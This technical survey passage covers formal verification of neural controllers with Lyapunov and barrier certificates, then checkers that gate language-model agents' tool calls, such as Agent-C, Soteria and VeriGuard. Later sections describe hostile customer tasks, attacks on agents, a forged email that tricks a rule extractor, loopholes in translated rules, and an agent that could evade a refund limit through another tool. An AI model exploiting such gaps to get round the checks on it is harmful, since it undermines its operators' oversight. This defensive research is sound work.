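V′ = −c·x² − c·x·v − (2 − c)·v²

V′ is −c at the state the solver found, so c has to be positive. Suppose training raises c too far, to 1.9. The solver then returns x = −0.5 and v = 1, where V′ = 1.25c − 2 = 0.375. For V′ to be negative at this state, c has to be below 1.6. Training now sets c to 1, which makes V′ equal to −V. The query is unsatisfiable, so the third candidate is a Lyapunov function.

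This procedure is counterexample-guided training, which alternates between training and using the solver to find a violating state to add to the training data. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used it to train a controller and a neural network V together, with dReal as the SMT solver.

### Regions of attraction and barriers

A correct V guarantees safety only for starts within a level set, meaning all states with V below some limit, that lies completely inside the checked region. V cannot rise, so the cart cannot leave such a set. Suppose the solver checked the cart for x and v between −1 and 1. A cart that starts at x = 0.9 with v = 0.9 is inside this region but rolls past x = 1, where the solver has checked nothing, before it turns round. The smallest value of V on the edge of the square is 0.75, so every start in the square with V below 0.75 is safe. Chang and colleagues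 call such a level set a region of attraction and consider its size the most important practical measure of a stabilising controller.

If the engineers only need the system to stay out of unsafe states, a barrier certificate is enough. This is a function W that is at most 0 in every starting state, above 0 in every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals 0. The system therefore can't cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones. The negated condition has three alternatives:

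(start and W > 0) or (unsafe and W ≤ 0) or (W = 0 and W′ ≥ 0)

The car's invariant in the section on vertical collision avoidance serves the same purpose, but people wrote it by hand. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares such certificates to the functions used to prove that a program terminates. He also describes a weaker kind, the control Lyapunov function, which proves only that in every state some action makes V fall. The system must then find that action while it runs, for instance by solving an optimisation problem. Training the controller together with V avoids this step.

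### What dReal answers

The cart's query contains only sums and products, so a solver for polynomial arithmetic can decide it. A pendulum's query also contains a sine term for gravity, and a smooth network adds an activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped function built from exponentials.

No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains sines. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas with sines can express every polynomial equation in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide all of those. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations and no sines, it is not known whether verification is decidable. In 2023, Omri Isac and three co-authors linked this question to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every formula about real numbers with sums,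 products and exp. Verifying such networks is decidable if and only if that algorithm exists. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes checks over an unbounded space as undecidable for both sine and tanh, but for tanh alone this goes further than the known results.

dReal works on bounded regions and gives up exactness on one side only. Its user chooses a small number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

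- "Unsatisfiable" means that the query has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that a slightly loosened query has a solution. Loosening turns V′ ≥ 0 into V′ ≥ −δ, for example.

A proof from dReal is therefore valid for the original condition, but a counterexample may only come close to violating it. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), dReal's tolerance makes the problem decidable and NP-complete.

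Like iSAT3, dReal searches over boxes of states. For each box, it calculates an interval containing every value of V and another containing every value of V′. It discards the box if these intervals rule out a violation, and otherwise cuts it in half. For the cart with c = 1, one such box has x between 0.5 and 1 and v between −1 and −0.5. The maximum of V′ there is −0.25, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 because it treats each term of V′ separately. Halving both sides of the box lowers the highest bound among the pieces to 0.06, and halving them again lowers it to −0.11, so dReal can discard all 16 pieces.

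### The ball around the target

At the target, V and V′ are both zero, so the target satisfies the negated condition and the query must exclude it. Excluding only the target can still leave false alarms nearby. At x = 0.05 and v = 0, the cart's V′ is −0.0025, so V is decreasing. But if δ is 0.01, the loosened query requires only V′ ≥ −0.01, which this point satisfies, so dReal may report a violation. A smaller δ moves the false alarms closer to the target but doesn't remove them.

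Chang and colleagues therefore leave out a small ball. For the cart, the query becomes

x² + v² ≥ ε and (V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0)

dReal loosens the first atom too, to x² + v² ≥ ε − δ. For c = 1, both V and −V′ are at least half of x² + v². With δ = 0.01, any ε above 0.03 therefore rules out false alarms. The resulting proof shows that the cart gets close to the target. It doesn't show what happens inside the ball, where a faulty controller could keep the cart moving back and forth for ever.

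### Four systems and their proved regions

Chang and colleagues use a network with tanh activations for V. A ReLU network would not work, because V′ depends on the slope of V and a ReLU has no slope at the point where it bends. Training reduces the Lyapunov risk, which measures by how much V is too low and V′ too high on sampled states. V starts with random weights, and the controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that engineers calculate by treating the physics near the target as linear. Near misses from dReal are harmless in this loop because they only serve as extra training states.

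| System | State variables | Training time | dReal time | Radius of the checked region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.5 |
| Ducted fan (hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | – |

Chang and colleagues give no unit for the times, which are probably seconds. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For the pendulum, they also compared V with a polynomial from sum-of-squares programming, an older method. The polynomial's region was an ellipse only 1.75 by 1.2 across. The pendulum was the only system for which the method's polynomial passed dReal's check. Yet many simulated runs left the polynomial's region, which cannot happen in a level set inside a checked region, so the region in the comparison probably extended beyond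 the part that dReal checked.

The two hardest results, for the fan and the balancing robot, are weaker than they look in the table. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for both after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal. With their final ε of 0.01, the excluded ball has a radius of 0.1, which for the balancing robot is a fifth of the radius of the whole region, although they describe the states in the ball as physically insignificant.

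Chang and colleagues mention that the controller is almost always linear in practice, so V is the only neural network in most of these queries.

### From SMT to bound propagation

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both the controller and V. A mixed-integer programming solver can check the stability condition and, like an SMT solver, returns either a proof or a counterexample. But in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues note that this requires a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. They attribute the limits of SMT solvers to the complexity of the functions, since the controller, the physics, the sensors and V all end up in one formula.

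Their own method does not use the solver during training. Quick gradient-based searches find the counterexamples instead, and α,β-CROWN checks the finished networks afterwards. The team changed how the verifier splits boxes of states so that it favours cuts at the target, where the condition holds with almost no margin and the bounds have to be tightest.

They also changed the condition. Earlier work required V to fall everywhere in a box and then looked for the largest level set inside it, although states outside that level set get no guarantee anyway. Yang and colleagues, who treat time as a series of steps, require this for every state in the box:

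(V falls by at least a fixed fraction and the next state is in the box) or V ≥ ρ

The second alternative exempts every state outside the level set V < ρ. Its negation, the query, is

V < ρ and (V does not fall enough or the next state is outside the box)

The level set may now extend past the edge of the box, and the region of attraction is the part of the level set inside the box. In the paper's example, a system with two state variables moves 10% closer to the target at each step, and V is the squared distance to the target. The new condition proves that every starting point in the square from −1 to 1 leads to the target. The older approach proves this only for the circle inscribed in the square, which covers about 79% of the area. In a six-variable version, the corresponding ball would fill only 8% of the box.

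The team used this method to verify controllers that do not receive the full state. One balances a pendulum using only measurements of its angle, while a second network estimates its speed. The query must then cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of state variables. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions mostly assumed that the controller had access to the exact state.

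### Lyapunov and safety checks in the 2025 competition

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of Lyapunov checks called LSNC-ReLU to the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe the system being checked as a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. Each check covers a random ring of states on which V lies between two values. A small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor replaces the equations of motion. This removes the sines and cosines that many ReLU verifiers cannot handle, but a proof then applies only to the network's approximation of the quadrotor.

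α,β-CROWN solved all 80 checks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. It is the only tool with a result on this set, and dReal did not take part in the competition, so these figures show no advantage over another method. The safety certificates for control tasks, on which Picid once gave a wrong answer, allow a direct comparison. They resemble barrier certificates: the solver has to show that no state which the certificate calls safe breaks the safety constraint, and that the system never leaves these states. There were 12 checks, on systems with two to six state variables:

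| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four tools found all six violations, but only two completed all six proofs. With so few checks, the ranking of the tools could easily change on another set.

For the same competition, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away parts of a box that cannot contain a violation and uses the smaller box to tighten the bounds inside the network. The team states that this reduces both problem size and total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions.

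Engineers still have to put each condition into a form that the verifier accepts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) says this is often the most subtle step. Control theory usually states these conditions on level sets, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. The tutorial rewrites Lyapunov, barrier and contraction conditions for boxes. Contraction means that any two paths of a system approach each other.

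### Where SMT solvers remain

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses the same training loop without the original solver. It collects violating states in a buffer and trains the controller and V on them. In a second stage, it adjusts both networks to enlarge the region of attraction.

Hu and colleagues still use dReal, mainly as a final check. Three faster search methods look for violations first, and dReal runs only when they find none. If dReal finds a violation, training continues with states from the box it returns. One example, an iron-ball system with three state variables, passed the check.

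Their method also deals with the excluded ball. Close to the target, the system behaves almost like a linear one, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to calculate. The error of the linear approximation grows with the distance r from the target, so the rate of change of the quadratic function is at most

−(λ − K·r)·r²

where λ describes how quickly the linear system settles and K how strongly the real one curves. If λ is 1 and K is 4, the function falls at every distance below 0.25. The program accepts a controller only if dReal's excluded ball fits well inside this zone. dReal's proof then brings the system into the ball, and the quadratic function brings it to the target.

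One step of this argument, the calculation of K, is not rigorous. The program measures the curvature at many sample points and takes the largest value, but the curvature could be larger between the samples. An interval calculation over the ball would give a proven bound. The equations of motion also depend on data. The engineers supply a list of functions that may occur in the equations, and the program calculates their coefficients from measurements. If the list is missing a function that occurs in the true equations, the proof applies to a different system from the real one.

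*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of SMT solvers in the training loop because they scale poorly with the number of state variables, and because dReal can return points that only nearly violate the condition, which can lead to extra rounds of training. Chang and colleagues did use dReal with six state variables, the same number as in LSNC-ReLU, but with relaxed conditions and mostly linear controllers.

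Kong and colleagues consider systems with random disturbances, where V can fall only on average. Their certificate has four conditions: V is never negative, it is at most 1 at the start, it is at least β in unsafe states, and its average rate of change is negative until the system reaches the goal or an unsafe state. The system then reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95%.

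The first method divides the state space into cells, calculates bounds for each condition in each cell, and trains the networks to reduce the worst violation the bounds allow. Once the bounds rule out any violation, the conditions hold everywhere, so the method needs no separate verifier. It worked for systems with up to five state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals would give 100,000 cells for five variables and 10 billion for ten.

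For larger systems, they train V on random samples instead, which worked with at least ten variables. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. The method does not show where that part lies.

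## Language-model agents: checking each action instead of the network

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and some of the text it writes is calls to tools. It can look up an order, issue a refund or cancel a flight. The software around the model carries out these calls, so a wrong one can cost money or reveal a stranger's data. Engineers put a checker between the model and the tools to compare each proposed call with written rules, rather than trying to prove conditions on the model itself.

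### Why the model stays out of the formula

Size alone makes a proof about the model impractical. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the experiments below, has 32 billion parameters, about 230 times as many as the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. A language model also runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so a query about a 300-token reply would need 300 linked copies of the network, as in bounded model checking.

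The model's operations are also harder to handle than ReLUs. Language models are transformers, networks in which a step called attention mixes information from different tokens. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which gives each token a score. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights. With two tokens, the first weight is

w1 = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2))

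and w2 has exp(s2) on top. Unlike a ReLU, softmax has no linear cases to split into, and no known algorithm decides every formula with sums, products and exponentials.

Simple bounds quickly become loose here. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens carry the value 10, the weighted average is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it gives a range from 5.4 to 14.6, and a deep transformer repeats this step in every layer. Researchers are working on tighter methods. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax exactly, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines an approximation of the network. A common goal in this field is local robustness, for example to small changes in the words of a sentence.

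Proving that a model is robust wouldn't show whether a refund is justified. There is no known formula for "harmful" over the model's raw inputs and outputs, just as there is none for "a pedestrian is visible". The same refund call can be correct for one customer and fraudulent for another, and the difference may appear only in the shop's database. Checking the call against the database is therefore a better way to decide whether the refund is justified than proving something about the model's text.

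### One rule and four known values

Suppose a shop allows a refund if

(amount ≤ 100 or APPROVED) and (days ≤ 30 or DEFECTIVE)

where "days" is the time since delivery. The agent proposes a refund of 250 for an item that arrived 12 days ago. The database contains no approval and no report of a defect. The second clause holds, but both literals in the first are false, so the checker blocks the call. The failed clause also shows what is missing, and the agent can ask a supervisor for approval.

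This check needs no solver because all four values are known. The checker only evaluates the formula, as the monitors for cars do with a proposed acceleration. The model's size doesn't affect the check, and the rule still applies after retraining.

A solver becomes useful when some values are open. The rule above limits each refund but not their sum. For two refunds on the same order without approval, an engineer can search for a way round the limit:

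r1 ≤ 100 and r2 ≤ 100 and r1 + r2 > 100

The solver might return r1 = r2 = 100, which means the agent could pay out 250 in three calls and the checker would allow each one. Replacing "amount" with the total refunded on the order fixes this, and evaluation is then enough again.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose another document tells the agent to refund every defective item immediately, without waiting for approval. The solver looks for a case in which one rule requires a refund and the other forbids it:

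DEFECTIVE and amount > 100 and not APPROVED

A defective lamp that cost 250 is such a case, and the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. Tests with only cheap items would miss this conflict. *MANTRA* (2026) uses SMT solving to validate benchmarks that test whether tool-using agents follow rules.

An open variable may also be an argument that the agent hasn't chosen yet, such as the refund amount. If the item arrived 40 days ago without a defect, no amount satisfies the refund rule, so the agent can drop the call before choosing an amount. If it arrived 12 days ago, any amount up to 100 satisfies the rule without approval.

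### Rules about the order of calls

Many company rules concern the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before showing order details". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks such rules with Z3 while the agent runs. Agent-C records every tool call with its inputs, its output and the relevant database values. Before each new call, it sends Z3 a query that joins the record, the proposed call and the rules with "and".

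In this query, "satisfiable" means that the call may go ahead, whereas in earlier sections it usually meant a violation. The meaning differs because the query treats future calls as open variables. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file leaves the rule unmet, but a later call can close the file, so the query is satisfiable and Agent-C allows the call. Now suppose a rule requires the agent to identify the customer before asking for order details. If the agent asks for the details first, no later call can fix the mistake, so the query is unsatisfiable and Agent-C blocks the call. It also blocks the call if Z3 finds no answer within its two-minute limit, so a timeout doesn't let a violation through.

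Agent-C cannot force the model to make a call that the rules still require. If the model tries to finish while a file is still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error. So Kamath and colleagues' theorem that a finished run obeys all the rules applies only to runs that end normally.

The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The team added 17 hostile tasks for each business, in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as sending a refund to a different account. Each cell in the table gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

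| Model and setting | Ordinary runs that broke no rule | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Hostile goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% | 29.4% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% | 11.8% / 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% | 3.9% / 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% | 2.0% / 0% |
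| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% | 13.7% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% | 5.9% / 0% |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a rule it has been given, so the perfect scores in the first column are expected. The last column is a more independent test because the team listed the harmful calls for each hostile task by hand. However, each setting has only 17 tasks, so 29.4% is five tasks.

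Kamath and colleagues measure how much the checks hinder the agent by counting completed tasks, not the permitted calls that Agent-C blocks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also broke no rule. An unrestricted agent that issues the right refund but identifies the customer too late gets no credit, which favours any tool that prevents violations. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based tool (38.7%), than with Agent-C, although about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs broke a rule. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without any checks.

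How Agent-C recovers from a blocked action also affects how many tasks the agent completes. For models with public weights, Agent-C can discard the last few tokens and let the model continue differently. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second.

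### Proving a plan before the first call

A checker that examines one action at a time may block an action too late. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the checker then forbids the new booking, the customer has no flight, even though the agent obeyed every rule. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model first write its plan as a small program with tool calls and branches. Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an SMT solver, checks the plan before any tool runs. Nobody knows yet what the tools will return, so the check has to cover every possible result.

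In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and calculates how long ago it was booked. It cancels the reservation if at most 24 hours have passed and refuses otherwise. The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan doesn't include this step, so the verifier rejects it and the model has to repair it.

Dafny also checks that the plan cannot get stuck. Suppose the model had written "cancel if hours < 24" and "refuse if hours > 24". The query for a dead end is

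not (hours < 24) and not (hours > 24)

and its solution is hours = 24, for which the plan has no next step.

To check rules about sequences, Soteria adds a step counter, a log of calls and a record of which tool results went into each variable. The record supports rules such as "the refund amount must come from the reservation". This rule rejects an amount the model invented, but it only requires the amount to depend on the reservation data, so on its own it would also accept a refund of twice the fare.

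The model may depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each call at run time. By then all past calls and the proposed one are known, so the monitor only has to evaluate the rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted next step. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, none of the four models broke a rule with Soteria, while the best of the other tools avoided violations in 93% of runs. The average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. The monitor would have blocked violations even without a plan, so the plan's main benefit is probably that the agent completes more tasks. Some plans are still only partly verified after the permitted number of repairs, and for these only the monitor provides the guarantee.

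### Attacks stopped and permitted actions blocked

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a prose rule into a Python function and a contract for that function. The verifier Nagini then proves that the function meets its contract. At run time, the function decides whether each action may go ahead.

On a benchmark of attacks against agents, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Asking a language model directly whether each action broke the rules also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard.

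The proof may not explain this difference. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, the attack rate had already reached zero before the proof step. The reaction to a violation also mattered a great deal:

| Reaction to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Stop the tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
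| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

A proof can still exclude errors that no attack in the benchmark triggered. But it covers only the function, whose inputs another language model extracts from the agent's text. Suppose the function correctly refuses refunds above 100 without approval. If that model sets APPROVED to true because of a forged email, the function allows the refund and still meets its contract. Taking the approval from a protected database would avoid this.

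On a set of web tasks with access rules, the VeriGuard checker caught 99% to 100% of violations, depending on the model, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. On questions about patient databases, it caught every violation and blocked no permitted actions.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks actions without an SMT solver. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, and training gives each rule a weight instead of making it absolute, because strictly enforcing a badly extracted rule would block too many safe actions. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. When it supervised a web agent directly, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map service. These shares are far below Agent-C's 100%, partly because a click on a web page has to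 be interpreted before any rule can apply to it, whereas a refund call has named fields that a program can compare with a database.

### From prose to logic

A solver enforces the formula it receives, even if the formula doesn't match the company's policy. One τ-bench policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Agent-C's formula for this rule has two alternatives:

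(same payment method as the order) or (the payment method's name contains "gift_card")

Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the second alternative doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. The formula therefore doesn't rule out a stranger's card, although the refund tool itself may reject it.

The paper's example for identifying customers errs in the other direction. The policy accepts either an email address or a name with a postcode, but the printed formula includes only the email lookup. On its own, it would block customers who give a name and postcode.

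The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy text. With these rules, Qwen3-8B scored the same on the ordinary shop tasks as it did with the handwritten ones, with no violations and 42.1% of tasks completed. This is encouraging, but the comparison didn't include the hostile tasks, and ordinary customers seldom try the cases that a faulty rule would miss.

Even a reversed comparison can go unnoticed. If the first clause of the refund rule were "amount ≥ 100 or APPROVED", every test with an approved refund would still give the right result. A test with an unapproved refund of 50 would expose the mistake.

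Simple checks can find some errors without a solver. *NOMOS* (2026) compares each translated rule with the list of arguments that the tool accepts. If a rule reads "amount" but the tool's argument is named "total", the rule has no value to compare. NOMOS found eight such rules for the airline and one for the shop, all of which would have blocked their tools permanently. In its version of another benchmark, AgentDojo, the missing value instead makes a prohibition false, so the rule never blocks anything. This error can remain hidden until someone exploits it, whereas a permanently blocked tool soon annoys users.

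A solver can help with ambiguous wording. Suppose a model translates "within 30 days" twice, once as days since purchase ≤ 30 and once as days since delivery ≤ 30. The solver searches for a case that satisfies one version but not the other, such as an item bought 35 days ago and delivered 28 days ago. A person can then decide which meaning the company intended. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies repeated translation to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and uses Z3 for its checks. If all the translations share the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

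Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates prose into logic. According to *VERAFI* (2025), which builds on the same approach, a language model turns written policies into SMT-LIB formulas and keeps a plain-language version beside each one, which makes it easier for a person to compare the formula with the original policy.

That comparison is still necessary because a proof that starts from a wrong translation doesn't reveal the mistake. He and colleagues went through their policies clause by clause and added missing rules by hand. Miculicich and colleagues say that their proofs depend on manual validation of the constraints. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify its checker for tool calls, but its guarantees also hold only relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

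### From rules about actions to proofs about consequences

The refund rule limits the agent's actions, but the shop may care more about their consequences, such as how much it loses to fraud. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose proving claims about such consequences. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

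In a gatekeeper design, the verifier checks the actions that a powerful AI proposes and allows only those it can prove acceptable. The control envelopes for cars and aircraft follow the same pattern on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model and "no collision" as the specification.

Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, had already defended this approach with Max Tegmark in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that even a very intelligent AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so a valid proof holds whatever the AI's goals are. An AI can do the difficult search for a proof without having to be trusted, because a small, simple program can check the result, much as Carcara checks Picid's certificates.

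### Objections about the world model and the specification

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it. Some of the most feared dangers, such as engineered pathogens, depend on biological processes that nobody can model in enough detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic who also develops software-testing tools, has raised similar doubts about world models and specifications.

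A correct proof can fail to protect the shop if the world model is wrong. Suppose the shop issues 1,000 refunds a month, each at most 100, and the model assumes that each has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, independently of the others. The shop then expects about ten fraudulent refunds a month. Losing more than 10,000 would take more than 100 of them, which is so unlikely under this model that a gatekeeper could easily prove the risk negligible. But if someone describes a loophole in an online forum and hundreds of people use it, the independence assumption no longer holds.

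Engineers can choose conditions that need less knowledge of the world. If the shop caps total refunds at 10,000 a month, it can't lose more than that to refund fraud in a month, whatever customers do. Similarly, a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any order not signed by an authorised laboratory, and checking the signature requires no model of biology. But once the shop reaches its cap, it must also refuse refunds to honest customers, and the signature requirement leaves the hard judgement to the laboratory.

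Critics object that no formula captures everything people mean by harm. The defenders' best answer is that a partial specification can still rule out particular disasters, just as the braking rule is useful without describing good driving. This works best if the agent can act only through a few tools with clearly defined effects. If the agent can browse the web and write programs, the specification has to cover many more ways of causing the same harm. For example, a rule that limits the refund tool doesn't stop the agent from sending money through the bank's website.
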